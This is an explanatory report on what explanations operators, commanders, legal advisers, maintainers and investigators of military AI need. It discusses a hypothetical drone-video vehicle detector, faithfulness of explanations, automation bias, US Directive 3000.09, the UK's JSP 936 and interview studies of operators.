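# Explainability requirements for military AI operators

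## What explainability means for the operator of a military AI system

An AI system is explainable if a particular person, doing a particular task in the time available, can get the explanations that the task needs. An explanation is information that helps someone understand why a system gave an output, how the system works or when it fails. Hospitals, lenders and courts also need explainable AI, but the need is particularly pressing for armed forces, which now use AI to detect objects in imagery, rank threats, suggest courses of action and steer vehicles. The people who work with these systems have to decide, often quickly, when to rely on them. In the broad sense, an operator is anyone who uses the system's output, or directs the system, during a military task.

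The difficulty comes mostly from machine learning. Developers train a model on many examples instead of writing rules that separate a tank from a tractor, and the training sets a very large number of internal values. An engineer can read every value and still be unable to say why the model labelled a particular shape a tank. *AI and Senior Managers*, a guide from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), warns managers that they can be certain of such a system's output but rarely of how the system arrived at it.

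### One box on a screen

In a hypothetical example, an army flies a small drone over farmland and feeds the video to a tool that marks possible military vehicles. When the tool finds one, it draws a box around it and prints a label and a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.87". *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) places detecting and identifying vehicles at the lower levels of understanding, and judging threat or intent at a higher one. The box means that a vehicle of this type is probably there. Somebody still has to work out whose it is, what it is doing and whether anyone should act.

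One afternoon a box appears next to a barn, half under some trees.

A video analyst has a few seconds before the camera moves on. She wants to know what in the picture triggered the tool so that she can look at it and judge for herself.

The commander has only minutes, and he sees the analyst's message, not the tool's box. He wants to know how far he can rely on that message, including how often boxes in wooded farmland turn out to be wrong and whether anything besides the tool supports this one. How information passes from tool to analyst to decision-maker is a separate research subject. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examined the equivalent problem in the British government at the request of two UK intelligence bodies.

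During the operation, the legal adviser has the same few minutes as the commander to judge whether the available information supports treating the object as a military target. Long before that, she or a colleague may have had weeks to consider whether the armed forces could lawfully use the tool at all. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note that the treaty doesn't define those terms and that some military AI may fall outside them. A tool that only marks video seems to be one of the unclear cases.

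The maintainer has days to find out why false detections have doubled since the unit moved north. The cause could be the new landscape, a dirty lens or last week's software update.

The investigator arrives after something has gone badly wrong, such as when somebody has fired on a combine harvester by a barn that was mistaken for a target. She has weeks or months to find out which version of the model was running, what the analyst saw on the screen, what the analyst passed on and how the commander interpreted it.

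All five want an explanation, but it's hard to think of a single display or document that would satisfy them all. An answer good enough for the investigator would be useless to the analyst, because she would no longer need it by the time she had read the first line.

### Explaining the tool and explaining the box

A global explanation describes how a system works in general, including its data, limits and typical failures. For the drone tool, it might be that the developer trained the model mainly on summer footage of open country, and that the model performs poorly under tree cover and tends to confuse large farm machinery with self-propelled guns. A local explanation describes why the system gave one output. For the box by the barn, it might be a coloured overlay on the pixels that raised the score.

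The commander's question is mainly global, as is the legal adviser's before fielding. The analyst's question is local when she is using the tool, but she will understand the answer much better if she learned in training how the tool behaves in general. Local explanations also don't cover objects the tool misses. If it fails to mark a vehicle, there is no box to ask about, and only a general knowledge of when the tool misses things will make the analyst look harder.

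Local explanations can also seem to apply more widely than they do. One way to produce them is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one on a reduced version of the problem. CREST cautions that a surrogate works on a local instance and may not generalise to others. An overlay that makes sense for the barn is therefore weak evidence that the tool will treat the next farm the same way.

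*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021) is the most developed treatment, for intelligence work, of whether an overlay counts as an explanation. It was written for CREST, which gets part of its funding from the UK security and intelligence agencies. In the report, explanation is a process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. CREST's summary of the report separates three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that typically occur together, such as a long hull, a warm engine and churned-up ground. A "belief" gives a reason why the cluster occurs, for instance that a tracked vehicle drove in recently. A "policy" justifies the belief and ties it to action, for instance that a warm tracked vehicle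 near the front is worth checking with another sensor.

On this account, the overlay shows features, and perhaps a cluster, but leaves the analyst to work out the rest. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, criticise alert screens for financial traders for the same reason. The screens show the features behind an alert but give the trader no way to question the reasoning that raised it. They add that machine-built models are more likely to be correlational than causal, so a person who infers a cause from the display may be adding something the model doesn't contain. CREST's guide describes the result as an explanatory void that people fill with their own beliefs and hunches.

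The report also recommends that explanations cover relevant causes and features, suit the audience, allow interaction and, where necessary, help the person act. These guidelines are derived from a conceptual framework, so they do not establish that an analyst with an interactive explanation would make fewer mistakes. The idea of common ground is still useful because it also applies between people. When the analyst writes her message to the commander, she is explaining too, and he does not receive the information she leaves out.

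### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can be false even when it convinces the analyst. Suppose the overlay highlights a long thin shape on top of the vehicle, with the caption "gun barrel visible". The analyst sees something like a barrel and agrees, but the model was actually responding to the churned mud around the vehicle, because nearly every tank in its training footage stood in mud like that.

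A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the output. Researchers contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with systems that combine images and text, points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. The caption might be right that there is a gun barrel by the barn, but if it is unfaithful, it won't help the analyst predict what the tool will do with the next image of a muddy field with a harvester in it.

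*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, argues that an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Such an explanation could mislead the analyst in a similar way, whereas with no explanation she at least knows that she has only a score.

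*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that seeing a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do with similar inputs. To test the drone tool's overlay, a tester could copy the frame with the barn and smooth out the mud while leaving the barrel in place. One group of observers sees only the tool's original output, and another sees the output with the overlay. Both then predict whether the tool will still draw a box on the altered frame. If the overlay is faithful, the second group should predict better across many such frames. If the overlay highlights the barrel when the tool actually relied on the mud, it will lead people to predict wrongly that the box will stay.

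That test looks at consequences because nobody can look up a model's "real reasons" and compare them with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. So when a supplier claims that an explanation is faithful, the claim means that it passed some particular test, and it is worth asking which one.

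### Accuracy is a separate matter

Explainability is different from reliability, though people often confuse the two. A version of the tool that drew correct boxes 98 times out of 100 without explaining them would be accurate but opaque. A replacement that marked anything longer than six metres and warmer than its surroundings would follow a rule anyone could fully understand, but it would also mark every bus in the district. A buyer who asks only for explainability could end up with the second tool.

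Reliability can also change over time. A 2022 paper by Emelia Probasco for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of software, similar to the drone tool, that recognises mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, then drifts until it manages only 98 per cent and mistakes the rest for civilian vehicles such as buses. Over 10,000 carriers, the number of errors rises from one to 200. An explanation of an individual box would not necessarily reveal the drift, and the maintainer would want error counts over time before any overlay.

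*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) separates good performance from evidence that a system decides for the right reasons. Buyers have reason to want both, because a good test record covers only the conditions of the test. A tool that identifies tanks by the mud around them may score very well on a test range where the tanks have churned up the ground, and then fail in a dry summer. A faithful explanation gives the buyer a chance of spotting the reliance on mud before the tool fails.

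### Relying on the tool at the right moments

The analyst ultimately needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Neither more trust nor more suspicion helps in itself. Suppose the tool draws 100 boxes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the 80 and rejecting the 20.

- An analyst who accepts everything gets 80 correct results.
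- An analyst who has become wary and rejects 20 boxes at random will on average throw out 16 good ones and 4 bad ones. She gets 68.
- An analyst who rejects 15 of the wrong boxes and only 5 of the right ones gets 90.

The wary analyst and the discerning one both reject 20 boxes, so the gain comes entirely from rejecting the right ones. An explanation is therefore useful only if it helps an analyst tell good boxes from bad. An overlay that makes her more confident in all 100 boxes does not improve the result, even if she likes having it.

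Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Baber and colleagues illustrate it with an earlier experiment by Morar and Baber in road traffic management. Participants chose an action to relieve congestion, saw the computer's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. They often treated the suggestion as something to confirm, and commonly missed that the computer was referring to a different slip road or had misread the traffic graph. Baber and colleagues consider a computer that is right more than 80 per cent of the time, but not always, especially awkward, because its suggestions need closer scrutiny than those of a poor system or a perfect one. They give no error rates in this account, and traffic management is very different from war, but many useful military tools will probably fall in that range of accuracy.

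### Leaving a trail for the investigator

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and human decisions led to an outcome. The US Department of Defense uses "traceable" more broadly, to include whether the relevant staff understand the technology. The investigator can do almost nothing without traceability, though the analyst doesn't need it while she is looking at the barn.

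An explanation for a forensic examiner is also harder to provide than a log file. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes what the examiner would need. The system must either store its explanations with its outputs or be able to regenerate them later, and a regenerated explanation should be identical to the original. If the examiner also wants to test variations, such as the same barn without the mud, the system must respond exactly as it would have on the day. According to the paper, this could be very costly for a model that keeps updating itself in use. In the example, the army must keep the old model itself, not just a record of its name.

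### Six kinds of recipient

"Interpretable to Whom?", a 2018 paper by researchers from IBM and Cardiff University, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom. It proposes six roles that people can hold in relation to a machine learning system and applies them to several scenarios, including a military operation to kill or capture a target. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the research.

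They use "explainability" to mean how far a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and "transparency" to mean how far it gives information about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability is what the person gets from both and can use. Other bodies define these terms differently. In the 2022 draft from the US standards institute NIST that CSET discusses, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying an algorithm, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output in context.

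| Role | In the 2018 military scenario | In the drone-video example | What Tomsett and colleagues think the role needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Staff of the coalition militaries and their contractors | Developer, maintainer | Explainability and transparency |
| Operators | Military analysts | Video analyst | Explainability; transparency if good queries depend on knowing the internals |
| Executors | Mission commander | Commander | Explainability; transparency is unlikely to matter much |
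| Decision subjects | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target | People in or near the marked vehicle | Explainability; sometimes transparency |
| Data subjects | Other individuals of interest and their associates | Anyone whose personal data is in the training footage, possibly nobody | Transparency |
| Examiners | Tribunal jurors | Tester, investigator, legal adviser reviewing the tool before use | Explainability and transparency |

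The most important distinction here is between operators and executors. Tomsett and colleagues define an operator as someone who gives the system inputs and directly receives its outputs, and an executor as someone who makes decisions using information from the operator. In everyday military usage, and under the broad definition, "operator" would cover both the analyst and the commander. A requirement that the tool be "explainable to the operator" could therefore produce an excellent screen for the analyst but no explanation for the commander who gives the order.

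The claim that executors need little transparency is doubtful in the military case. The commander wants to know how well the tool works in wooded farmland, which depends partly on what footage the developer trained it on, and the paper's own definition counts that information as transparency. CSET also leans against the claim. It argues that a junior operator under stress needs to understand what a recommendation means and may find an explanation of how the system reached it unhelpful in the moment, while leaders with more time may need that explanation to question the assumptions built into it. Both papers base these arguments on scenarios, without data from commanders.

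Explaining more to everyone is not the aim either, because explanations could help the enemy. The enemy is a decision subject, meaning someone the system makes decisions about, and Tomsett and colleagues note that he would want to know how to avoid being detected and shot. They suggest that a system's owners could give different roles different levels of access to explanations.

The scheme, presented as a first draft, has gaps. Its military scenario includes front-line personnel but assigns them no role. The legal adviser fits two rows, examining the tool before it enters service and advising the commander afterwards. An instructor who teaches analysts when to doubt the tool has no obvious row. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes in general for being too coarse and too static, and for confusing people's expertise with what they need to know. An auditor, for example,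 may want the same fine-grained detail as a developer without having the developer's training. In a small unit, one officer may both watch the video and give the order. The roles are still a decent checklist for a buyer who doesn't treat them as job titles.

### How a military programme runs

Armies mostly get tools like this one through procurement, and somebody has to write down during that process what the analyst, the commander and the rest should receive. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical procurement cycle into six phases, which might go as follows for the drone tool.

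1. *Assessment of operational requirements.* The army establishes that its analysts cannot watch all the video it collects, and asks whether software is the right remedy.
2. *Specification of technical requirements.* It sets out what the tool must do: which vehicles, in what terrain, with how many errors and how much delay, and what the screen must show.
3. *Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders.* It looks at what companies can offer and invites bids.
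4. *Evaluation, negotiation and selection.* It compares the bids, tries out the products if it has the means, and chooses.
5. *Contract and delivery management.* The supplier delivers and the army checks the delivery.
6. *Review.* The army looks at how the purchase turned out.

A requirement states what a system must do or provide. The supplier builds to it, the buyer pays for it, and testers check whether the delivered system meets it before acceptance. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the military's task in the second phase is to produce requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable" before it invites bids. "The tool shall be explainable" fails at least the testability criterion, because a supplier could deliver any overlay and claim to have complied, and a tester would have no grounds for disagreeing.

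Opacity causes trouble for the buyer during testing, as well as for the operator. Conventional acceptance tests assume that the same inputs and conditions produce predictable results, as they do for an aircraft or a missile. For learned systems, evaluators depend mainly on simulation and operational trials, which Goussac and Boulanin say give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails. Engineers struggle to locate the source of a failure without an explanation of how the system gets from input to output, so the army's testers have their own use for explanations months before any analyst sees the tool.

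For AI and other software-heavy systems, the six phases often overlap and repeat. The older sequential model developed around hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Two defence technology firms told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service, with continuous updates over a network. The overlay that passed its acceptance test in March may then belong to a model that the supplier replaced in June, and the analyst and the investigator will find out only if the contract required the supplier to record the change and tell them.

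## What military policy requires

The ministry's existing AI rules determine part of what the army buying the drone-video tool must ask for, even before any supplier is involved. The American and British texts need close reading because words like "appropriate", "relevant" and "should" determine how much anyone is obliged to give the analyst.

### Directive 3000.09 and the tool on the drone

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets out the American rules on autonomy in weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive with the same title. It binds the department's own people, from the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to commanders in the field, and applies to companies only through their contracts.

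The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons with software that identifies possible targets or cues them to an operator, provided the operator still decides which to engage.

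The video tool therefore seems to fall outside the directive when it runs on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if the commander later orders a strike because of the box by the barn. The directive applies if the army puts the same software on an armed drone, where it cues targets to the person who fires, even though the two screens could look identical.

Department of Defense policy has two requirements on explanation for covered systems. Designers must give the hardware and software appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which is the policy's only use of "explainable". The interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about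 targets. The 2012 edition already called for an interface that trained operators could readily understand, and the 2023 rewrite added the clause about explainable technologies.

Read literally, the new clause is about people who can explain the technology. An engineer in the programme office who could explain the model well might satisfy it, even if no operator could. The department doesn't define "relevant personnel", and it ties the whole passage to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the system, so the standard is stricter when the danger is greater.

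The interface rule does mention the operator, but it requires an understandable interface rather than explanations of the system's outputs. The department's only example is a display that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display need not explain why the software marked a particular shape as a tank.

The directive's rules on training give operators more. The armed services must set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Such training amounts to a global explanation of how the system works in general, but the directive does not as clearly entitle operators to a local explanation of a particular output.

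### Two reviews, and the systems that skip them

Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
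| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the interfaces, training and doctrine allow it |
| Understanding | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Trained operators can readily understand the interface; operators and commanders have and use training on the system's limits |
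| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Legal review is complete |

Only the second review explicitly checks whether operators can understand the interface. The first review covers this indirectly, mainly through the ethical principles, one of which requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

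The first review also comes later than its name suggests. The Department of Defense dates formal development from "Milestone B" in its largest programmes, and in others from a point after the preliminary design review. So engineers may have sketched the operator's screen well before any senior official asks about human judgment. If the fielding review then finds that operators can't make sense of the display, the weapon will already be nearly finished.

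Many systems never go through either review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment, but not against people. The armed version of the drone tool would probably count as semi-autonomous. The interface and explainability rules would still apply to it, but officials would check compliance through the ordinary process for buying and testing weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in an urgent case, though the design rules would still apply.

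The directive sets no numerical standards, such as a time within which an operator must understand a display or a share of operators who must interpret it correctly. Instead, the department requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to jointly produce "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the ethical principles, so the people who wrote the policy knew that testers couldn't use it yet.

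### The directive under review

A June 2026 memorandum from President Trump requires a new version of the autonomous weapons directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have run out in early September. No new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to quote. A replacement could arrive at any time, so anyone drafting a contract should first check the department's list of directives.

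It's hard to predict how a new version would address explainability. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the memorandum under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference. Accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. Operator understanding doesn't appear under any of the four headings, but a news summary of a memorandum is weak evidence of how other people will word a directive.

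The central requirement in the current directive is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. That is a reasonable defence of the wording, but because the directive does not specify how much judgment the person firing should exercise, it cannot be used to work out how much explanation that person needs.

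According to the same article, it is unclear where the directive would place AI that combines incoming data and proposes courses of action to a commander. Like the video tool, such software can shape a decision to use force without being part of a weapon, so it may fall outside the department's most specific rules about what users should understand.

Military doctrine may be changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The document envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If this change happened, operators would need explanations that help them quickly spot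 problems in an action already under way, rather than reasons for starting one.

Congress could put its own standard into law through the defence bill for fiscal 2027, but the bill still seemed unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support for a new autonomous warfare command. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests. That section concerns who runs the systems. Until the bill becomes law, anything it contains on human judgment has no force, and the standard rests on a directive that the department can rewrite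 itself.

### What the British rules add

The British counterpart is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets rules for the whole ministry. This one applies to AI in weapons and elsewhere, and its examples include object detection, recognition and identification software for surveillance. It therefore covers the drone-video tool whether or not the drone is armed. It also covers software that develops courses of action.

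The British rules also apply earlier. Under paragraph 13, staff must implement the requirements "from the outset" of any capability development in which the ministry's needs lead to the use of AI. Older systems should comply as far as possible. All ministry staff have this duty in every phase, from before the first concept to disposal, and the ministry specifically mentions requirements managers, the units that run trials and end users. It says compliance should be shared between it and its suppliers, but any firm duty on a supplier would have to come from the contract.

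"Understanding" is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and the means of achieving this must be an explicit part of the system's design. The UK MoD spells this out in paragraphs 59 to 65:

- Understanding comes from a combination of transparency and explainability.
- Project staff must identify the groups that deal with the system and analyse what each group does with it, to work out how much it needs to understand.
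- Explanations should suit each group, since not everyone needs to know every aspect of the design.
- Project staff must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account, which may limit what a group can see. If so, the project should find another way to give it enough understanding.
- If the AI interacts with other systems, people should understand its behaviour within the whole arrangement.

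The ministry uses "must" for the analysis of each group's needs and for the limits that security, privacy and intellectual property impose. A team buying the drone tool therefore has to work out what the analyst, the commander and the maintainer each need to understand. The ministry uses "should" for giving each of them a suitable explanation, although its general principle requires a means of understanding. It doesn't reconcile these two provisions, so a careful buyer would follow the stricter one.

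This is the same idea as the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues, except that the ministry leaves each project to draw up its own list. That avoids some of the gaps in a fixed scheme. For example, the instructor, who did not clearly fit any of the six roles, can be included, but only if somebody remembers to add him.

Two other rules in the UK MoD publication matter to people who never see the tool's screen. Staff must state when they have used AI to help produce a document or image, and for high-risk products, information about how the AI was developed, used and assured should be available to the person who owns the risk of the decision. The analyst's message to the commander looks like a document produced with the help of AI, so if she writes only "armoured vehicle by the barn", she has probably broken the rule. Where AI gives advice to an operator, the project should also identify other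 sources of information and where they come from, to show how much influence the advice may have. For the barn, that could mean a second sensor or a report from troops nearby. Following these rules would help someone decide how far to rely on the model, though it would not explain the model itself.

### When a single decision has no explanation

In paragraph 60, however, the UK MoD accepts that it may be difficult or impossible to explain in understandable terms how a machine learning system reached an individual decision. It says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It argues that staff may be unable to explain a single operation, but can use testing to understand the overall level of risk and judge whether the system is safe and effective enough to use.

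Good reasons support this position. If a buyer requires a reason for every output and the technology can't supply a faithful one, the supplier has a strong incentive to provide one that merely sounds convincing. Testing also suits the commander, who mainly wants to know the system's error rates.

It helps the analyst much less. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 boxes were wrong, and a test report with the result "80 per cent correct" would not help her pick out those 20. But suppose the testers had broken the result down by terrain and found that 14 of the 20 errors came from the 20 boxes near trees. If she rejected every box near trees and accepted the other 80, she would make 88 right decisions, compared with 80 if she accepted them all. A detailed test record can therefore partly substitute for an explanation, provided the details are visible on her screen.

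In the other 12 cases, she would have thrown out six real vehicles near trees and accepted six false ones in the open. To correct these harder errors, she would need information about the individual box, such as an explanation for it or another view of the scene. The ministry requires projects to tell operators what conditions the AI is designed for, but it doesn't expressly require them to give error rates for each condition.

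The investigator has a similar problem. If someone fires on a combine harvester, the overall error rate won't show why the tool marked that machine that day. Records of the model version and the footage would still help her reconstruct what happened, but the ministry could comply fully with paragraph 60 without being able to tell her why the tool marked the harvester.

Two people can therefore read the same document and disagree about whether a missing explanation is acceptable. The buyer can cite the principle that relevant people must understand the system's outputs, while the supplier cites paragraph 60. Much depends on whether understanding the outputs "appropriately" means that the analyst knows the reason for this box or knows how reliable the boxes are in general. The UK MoD also lets projects tailor the rules when full compliance isn't possible, as long as they assess and manage the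 extra risk. A contract that specified the required explanations would avoid most of the disagreement.

The ministry requires projects to define clear performance targets for the conditions in which the AI will operate and to demonstrate that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. It leaves the figures to each project and sets no equivalent target for understanding. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the AI Model Arena, a pilot scheme that the ministry launched in November 2025, measures models on four criteria (performance, reliability, robustness and security), none of which is explanation.

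The 2024 text is only Part 1. The ministry planned for Part 2 to include a framework for assessing ethical risk and more detail on the senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence. It is unclear whether Part 2 has since been published. Goussac and Boulanin cited Part 1 in February 2026.

### How far other governments agree

Goussac and Boulanin compare nine policy documents from 2019 to 2025. Four come from national governments (France, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan), one from the European Parliament and one from NATO. The other three are international declarations: an American-led one from 2023, a "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit, and a declaration on human control of weapons from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Some are broad political statements and others are closer to technical guidance.

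They write that all the frameworks require relevant personnel to have an adequate understanding of the AI's capabilities, limits and outputs. However, their table marks one of the nine documents, apparently the Paris declaration, as lacking the principle of "traceability, explainability and understanding". It is still the second most common of the table's seven principles, behind the principle of reliability, safety and security.

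The score overstates the agreement because the row combines three different things. The 2020 American principle, "traceable," covers whether staff understand the technology and whether others can audit the methods. The British principle, "understanding," also covers the system's outputs. A government could meet the American principle with good documentation and a training course, without giving the analyst any on-screen explanation of the system's outputs. Goussac and Boulanin see a similar split between requirements for competent personnel and requirements for transparent systems, and they say that making either measurable is challenging.

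These documents are policy commitments that supplement the law but are not legally binding. The main legal duty that bears directly on buying military AI is the review required by Article 36, whose text does not mention explaining anything to an operator. Some governments are also wary of adding rules. Goussac and Boulanin report that Ukraine's digital ministry does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in the defence sector, because it wants to innovate quickly. Brave1, a state-backed scheme, lets Ukrainian units order equipment from an online market. Technologies that go through the scheme reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

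### What programmes do with the rules

There is a little American evidence on whether officials do what policy requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. It asked them about six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

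Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials reported that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which matters because the system's accuracy can drift.

The status of the tenets may be part of the reason. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, although the Pentagon had signalled that staff should implement them. Directive 3000.09 sets a firmer rule for weapons by requiring AI to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, which is built around six tenets. A surveillance tool outside the directive isn't subject to that requirement.

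Understaffing is another likely reason. Officials told the reviewers that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon had authorised its responsible AI division to hire ten people in 2023, but according to KJZZ only three of the posts were filled by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

Ten officials can't represent the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, and some of their projects were at an early stage, when unfinished requirements are normal. The tenets also cover more than explanation, so "not aligned" might refer to something other than explanation. The answers from officials who saw no misalignment are even less informative, because a project's requirements could follow every tenet and still produce an overlay that no analyst can use. Finding that out would require asking the analysts.

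## What operators and others say they need

Researchers have rarely asked operators of military AI what they need from explanations. The three studies that come closest to the drone-video tool had 38 participants in total: 18 professionals who had worked with AI or autonomous systems, 12 developers and users of AI, and eight civilian air traffic controllers. Few, if any, seem to have been operating a military AI system at the time. Their answers are still useful, partly because they contradict what many developers of explainable AI had assumed.

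### Eighteen professionals, seven questions

The largest of the three studies, by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable AI*, was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The researchers used professional contacts to find and interview former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and independent consultants. Between them, the interviewees had worked with battle management systems, drone control, image recognition and decision aids for intelligence analysis. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees.

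The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. Seven prepared questions covered whether participants relied on AI, how it had been explained to them, what they needed to know to do their jobs properly, and when more knowledge would have helped. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme, which they acknowledge involved subjective judgement.

Four of the 18 participants described themselves as end-users, but none of them was mainly an end-user at the time. Thirteen participants talked about what other people needed to understand, and they did this more often than they affirmed a need of their own. So the evidence about someone like the video analyst comes largely from people who don't do her job, though they may know it well from having done similar work or from building systems for her.

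### What "about half" means

The best-known finding is that only about half of the participants wanted explanations, or better ones, although Hoffman's team had expected everyone to want them. The consent form told participants that people sometimes call AI systems black boxes, and that the research would help tailor explanations to their roles. If that wording had any effect, it probably made people want explanations more, so it probably doesn't explain the indifference.

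It's less clear what the half had in common, because the two versions of the study describe them differently. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, a 2021 preprint by Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, reports that about half said they always needed better explanations. The discussion in the 2023 paper describes half as interested in receiving explanations and the rest as indifferent or uninterested. Someone who wants an explanation on most days, but not always, would be in the half only under the 2023 wording.

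The smaller counts are also imprecise. Only three participants explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI works, and four said they didn't care or didn't need to know. The paper says that eleven participants saw circumstances in which they or others would need to drill down into technical detail, but it lists only ten. Two of those ten, participants 12 and 18, are also among the four who said such detail was unnecessary. This overlap may not be a mistake, because the tallies mix what people said about themselves with what they said about others, and a person can want the detail for one job and not for another. The paper also attributes one answer to a participant 19, although the study had only 18 participants. The broad finding still holds, but percentages from it are too unreliable to use in a business case.

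Some of the indifference may stem from the kind of explanation offered. The team had mostly seen systems that produce heat maps, tables of feature weights and decision trees, each explaining a single output. Five participants complained that explanations were always either too superficial or too detailed. People who have seen only bad explanations could reasonably say they don't want more. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people in every role want a satisfying understanding of something, at least sometimes, even if they would rather not be given an explanation.

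### The data, the failures and somebody to ask

Eleven or twelve of the 18 participants (the paper gives two slightly different lists) wanted to know what data had gone into the system, or to see how its outputs changed with its inputs. They asked what data the developers had trained it on, what biases that might have caused, and whether the data matched the situation in front of them. One participant wanted "the universe in 30 seconds", including how well the training data fitted what he or she was analysing that day. For the drone tool, much of that would fit on one line of the screen, such as "trained mainly on open country in summer; today's area is wooded".

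Participants also wanted to know about edge cases, meaning situations at or beyond the limits of what the system can handle. They thought trainers should teach how a system fails and misleads users, as well as how it works. One pointed out that users will care more about edge cases the sooner they run into them. If a system struggles with woodland, for example, an analyst whose drone flies over woodland every afternoon will meet edge cases constantly. Hoffman's team suggest that the system should warn users when it is approaching an edge case, which is more demanding than explaining an output afterward.

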